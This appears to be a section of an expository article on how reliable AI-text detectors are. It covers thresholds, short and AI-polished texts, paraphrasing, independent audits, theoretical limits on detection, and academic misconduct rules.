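Raising the threshold doesn't always help either. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages, all from before 2020. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.71% of them, about 14 passages, at a threshold of 0.1 and the same share at 0.9. All of the flagged passages therefore scored at least 0.9, and a school that acted only on very high scores would have made the same false accusations. On restaurant reviews, Pangram's best threshold was 0.002, so a score of 0.01 was evidence of AI, although most people would read it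 as near-proof of a human author.

The percentage a detector reports may not be a probability. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, a mathematical essay on detection, points out that "98% AI-generated" could be a rescaled model score, a rank within a reference collection, or the share of sentences that look AI-written. Even a true probability could reach 100% only if no person could have written the text, which is a bold assumption about ordinary prose.

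### Short texts

A short text gives a detector little evidence. OpenAI called its 2023 classifier "very unreliable" below 1,000 characters (roughly 150 to 200 words). Jabarian and Imas tested passages of under 50 words, such as brief product reviews. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 1 for Pangram, 0.78 to 1 for GPTZero, and 0.57 to 0.79 for an open RoBERTa detector, depending on the genre and generator. Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of the human passages in a genre and GPTZero up to 3.3%, but the sample had only 160 human passages, so these rates depend on a handful of texts. The third commercial detector, Originality.ai, reasonably did not score some of the passages because they were too short.

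### Texts that a person and an AI wrote together

The formula above assumes that every text is either human or AI-generated. A human text that a chatbot has polished fits neither label, and detectors treat such texts inconsistently. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) tested detectors on human texts that language models had polished to different degrees. A detector based on GLTR flagged 6.8% of the untouched texts and 40.9% of those that GPT-4o had polished as lightly as possible. After equally light edits by Llama 2 7B, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the texts, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. Whether these flags count as errors depends on how mixed text is labelled, but a student who used a chatbot to fix a few phrases would hardly expect the same verdict as one who had it write the essay.

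In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) replaced the verdict with an estimate of how much an AI has changed a text. They distinguish two kinds of mixture. If a student writes one paragraph and a chatbot writes the next, software can look for the boundary. If the chatbot rephrases the student's whole draft, every sentence has the student's ideas in the chatbot's words, so no label for a single sentence would be right.

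EditLens is for the second kind. The researchers took human texts from before 2022 and had three models edit them, using 303 different instructions that ranged from fixing mistakes to rewriting. They measured how much each edited text differed from its original. One measure is the share of phrases in the edited text that have no close match in the original, so a text with 30 new phrases out of 100 scores 0.3. A text that was only cut scores 0, since every remaining phrase has a match. The researchers then fine-tuned a language model with 24 billion parameters to predict this share from the edited text alone. The measures agreed moderately well with three experienced readers who judged which of two edited versions an AI had changed more.

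The user can then choose a threshold to suit a rule. On a test set of human, AI-edited and fully AI-generated texts, EditLens separated human texts from the other two kinds with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for Pangram. At separating fully generated texts from the rest, EditLens got 94% and Pangram 92%. Fast-DetectGPT, a zero-shot detector, got 69% on the first task and 91% on the second. Binoculars did poorly on both, but its accuracy and F1 scores match those of a program that labels every text AI, so its threshold probably failed. Three of the four EditLens researchers work for Pangram, and the test texts came from the same pipeline as the training texts. EditLens's advantage on lightly edited text is still plausible. Shan and colleagues found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text and "consequently" 21 times as often, and a model that processes the words themselves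 can use this, while a short list of style features can't.

EditLens infers the amount of editing from a text's style, without comparing the text with its original at prediction time. A person who naturally writes like a chatbot would therefore score as heavily edited.

*MixDetect* (2026) estimates AI editing word by word and separates its scope from its intensity. Two texts could both score 0.2 overall, one because an AI lightly reworked half of it (0.5 × 0.4) and the other because an AI replaced a fifth of it outright (0.2 × 1). The score falls when people edit AI-generated text and hardly changes when one person edits another's writing, as it should.

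PAN, a workshop on text forensics, has run a detection contest called Voight-Kampff since 2024. In the first edition, described in Webis' *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Authorship Verification* (2024), entrants received two texts and had to decide which one a person had written. This is easier than judging a single text because the detector only has to rank the two and needs no threshold.

The 2025 edition moved to single texts, some of them altered to hide their origin, and added a second task on the extent of human–AI collaboration. For this task, entrants sorted texts into six categories, including machine-written text that a person had edited. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff et al., 2025) reports that the best of 21 systems had an F1 score of 0.65 and the best baseline 0.48, although the collection had more than half a million examples.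 The organisers did not repeat the second task in 2026, according to *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe et al., 2026).

PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025) includes among its measures C@1, which allows a detector to leave a text undecided. An undecided text earns partial credit equal to the share of all texts that the detector got right. A detector that gets 76 of 100 texts right and 4 wrong, and leaves 20 undecided, scores 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.76 ≈ 0.91. Guessing on those 20 would bring it to about 0.86. Most commercial detectors have no such incentive to withhold a verdict, though a school might well prefer a detector that often gives no answer.

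### Paraphrasing and disguise

Most detectors do worse when a second model rewords AI-generated text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, measured a drop of about 15% in the performance of OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, though the detector still improved as texts got longer. Trained detectors have tended to withstand rewording better than zero-shot ones. Detection products also differ widely. When Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through a commercial tool that claims to make text look human, Pangram's miss rate stayed low, while GPTZero missed about half of the passages or more in most genres.

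These losses make the absence of a flag weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Suppose half of a set of essays are AI-generated and the detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. An essay it doesn't flag still has a 9% chance of being AI-generated. If rewording cuts the TPR to 50%, that chance rises to 34%. Flags also become less reliable, because the detector catches fewer AI-generated essays but wrongly flags just as many human-written ones. If 5% of the essays are AI-generated, the same drop in TPR lowers the share of flags that are correct from 83% to 72%.

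### What independent audits found

Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from novels, news, blogs, résumés and reviews, and on matching AI versions by GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. Pangram missed between 1% and 3% of the AI passages, depending on the generator.

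They recommend that a buyer fix a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will accept, and then compare how much AI text each detector misses under that cap. Pangram was the only detector to meet a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy. Their sample is too small to test their strictest cap, 0.01%, since one false positive among 1,992 passages is already a rate of 0.05%. They also set the thresholds on the same passages they used for the comparison, so the results show each detector at its best.

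The audit's open-source comparison, a RoBERTa trained on GPT-2's output, flagged 95% of the human passages at a threshold of 0.5. This is hard to reconcile with *Who Writes What*, where a detector described the same way flagged 6.6% of the human texts in RAID. The audit may have read the detector's score backwards. If so, a detector that classed both human writing and modern AI text as not GPT-2's would seem to flag both, and this one flagged over 98% of the AI passages too. Either way, a detector trained on a 2019 model's output poorly represents open encoders in general, so its result shouldn't count against them.

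Epoch AI, a research group, tested the detectors available in June 2026 on text from newer generators (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each by 99 published writers, all from before ChatGPT. The models wrote the AI texts either from a simple request or in imitation of one of these writers.

| Detector | Human passages flagged (of 495) | AI passages missed, simple request (of 297) | AI passages missed, imitating a writer (of 297) |
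|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 | 32 |
| Originality.ai | 19 | 1 | 53 |

All three detectors did worst on imitations of scientific writing, missing between 24% and 29%. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were passages of fiction. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that Originality.ai reliably recognised human texts in a different test by the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, while some other detectors failed on every text. That test covered only human writing, so a detector that never flagged anything would have got a perfect score.

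The false positive rate could be as high as about 0.6%, even though none of the 495 passages was wrongly flagged as AI-generated. It could be higher for ordinary writers, because the passages are by well-known authors whose work is on the web, and companies may have trained their detectors on it.

Free detectors have done much worse. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) tested seven on generators and genres that were new to them, including peer reviews, code and dialogue in four languages.

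| Detector | Type | AUROC | AI texts caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 0.85 | 58% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 0.84 | 49% |
| MAGE's Longformer | Supervised | 0.68 | 11% |
| LogRank | Zero-shot | 0.78 | 9% |
| PHD | Zero-shot | 0.68 | 8% |
| RADAR | Supervised | 0.60 | 5% |
| T5Sentinel | Supervised | 0.52 | 3% |

LogRank, which uses token ranks, scored only 0.06 below Fast-DetectGPT in AUROC but caught less than a fifth as many AI texts. Across all of Tufts and colleagues' tests, AUROC tracked the true positive rate most closely at false positive rates between 40% and 60%, which no school would accept. The human texts were also longer than the AI ones in most tasks, which Tufts and colleagues expected to make them easier to recognise, so the results may overstate how well the detectors work. Asking the models to sound human made almost no difference to detection,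 but having them rewrite human answers lowered the detection rates of the better detectors.

### Is there a limit in principle?

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) began the theoretical dispute with *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, which treats human writing and AI writing as two probability distributions over all possible texts. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. If 55% of AI texts and 45% of human texts have some trait and the two are otherwise alike, TV is 0.1.

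Any detector picks out a set of texts to flag, so its TPR can't exceed its FPR by more than TV. That puts a ceiling on the whole curve of TPR against FPR. The ceiling starts at TV when the FPR is 0, rises in a straight line and reaches 1 when the FPR is 1 − TV. The area under it has two parts, (1 − TV²)/2 below the sloping stretch and TV below the flat one, which gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

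If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and AI text is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. Catching 90% of AI texts with a false positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The theorem holds for any two distributions, but the pessimistic conclusion also assumes that better models imitate human writing more closely and so shrink TV. Sadasivan and colleagues support this assumption with exact TV calculations for small artificial languages and with estimates for GPT-2, whose larger versions came closer to human text. But today's chatbots are trained to do more than imitate people. Post-training gives them a recognisable style, which probably explains why Pangram flagged their text far more often than text from base models. The bound would become a practical limit on detection if developers set out to remove that style.

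Chakraborty and colleagues accept the bound but reply that it applies to a single sample. With n independent samples from the same source, the distance between the two combined distributions approaches 1 exponentially fast unless the two sources are identical. If the distance for a single sample is δ, the number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to 1/δ², so halving that distance quadruples the number needed.

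If a trait occurs in 55% of AI texts and 45% of human ones, judging a single text by it gives 55% accuracy. With 100 texts from the same author, checking whether more than half have the trait gives about 84% accuracy, and with 1,000 texts, about 99.9%. In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

This reply also depends on all the samples coming from one source, which is not the case if a student wrote half of an essay. The samples must also be independent, and sentences from an essay on one topic are not. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent samples, but these are less informative, so more of them are needed. Their best possible detector also knows the distributions of both human and AI text exactly, which no real detector does. Their main example is a social-media account with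 many posts, which suits the theorem much better than a single essay does.

Schnell argues that the two results don't contradict each other, since one concerns how close the distributions of human and AI text are and the other concerns how much evidence there is. Schnell objects to both because there is no single distribution of human writing. A novelist, a schoolchild and a scientist writing in a second language all write differently, and a general detector has to distinguish all of them from every AI model.

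More text can even make a false accusation worse. Suppose an honest student uses the trait in 55% of her texts. A test comparing 1,000 samples of her writing with the average person's would wrongly identify her as a chatbot with 99.9% confidence. Extra samples remove chance errors, but not the error of comparing her with the wrong population. Comparing her essay with her own earlier writing would be fairer, and the bound still applies because its human distribution can be one person's.

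### Accusations and rules

A flag supports only the claim that a text resembles AI writing. According to Schnell, an accuser must also show that an AI produced the text, that this particular student used it, and that the use broke a rule. Each claim needs its own evidence. A student can be the real author of an essay and still have used forbidden help, while another can be flagged for using a permitted grammar tool.

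Some institutions skip these steps. *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (2026), which examines detectors of Chinese text, describes rules under which students can lose their degrees, and their supervisors the right to supervise, if more than 20% of a thesis counts as AI-generated. Commercial detectors have also given scores above 50% to Wang Bo's *Preface to the Pavilion of Prince Teng*, which was written in 675. The date rules out AI in that case, but a student with the same score has to find other evidence, unless the hearing board, like the ones at Washington State University, rules "not responsible" when the score is the only evidence. That ruling means the evidence was too weak, not that the student was innocent, so counts of dismissed cases can't measure how often detectors cause wrongful accusations.

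*Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* recommends judging drafts, revision logs and oral defences instead of a single score, and requiring companies to publish independently audited error rates before anyone uses their detectors for serious decisions. Schnell's statistical reason for the oral defence is that a detector has only the evidence in the finished essay, while an examiner can choose each question in light of the last answer. Nerves and fluency also affect the answers, so an oral defence tests whether students understand their essays but doesn't settle who wrote them.

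Rules that allow some AI help are the hardest to enforce. Some conferences let reviewers use a language model to polish a peer review but not to write one. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested five detectors, and all of them wrongly flagged too many polished reviews as AI-written, even when a verdict of "mixed" counted as human. A complete ban doesn't solve the problem, because detectors disagree about polished reviews. Pangram labelled 74.7% of them human, while GPTZero labelled 10.5% human, so most reviewers who polished with a chatbot would escape detection by Pangram but not by GPTZero.
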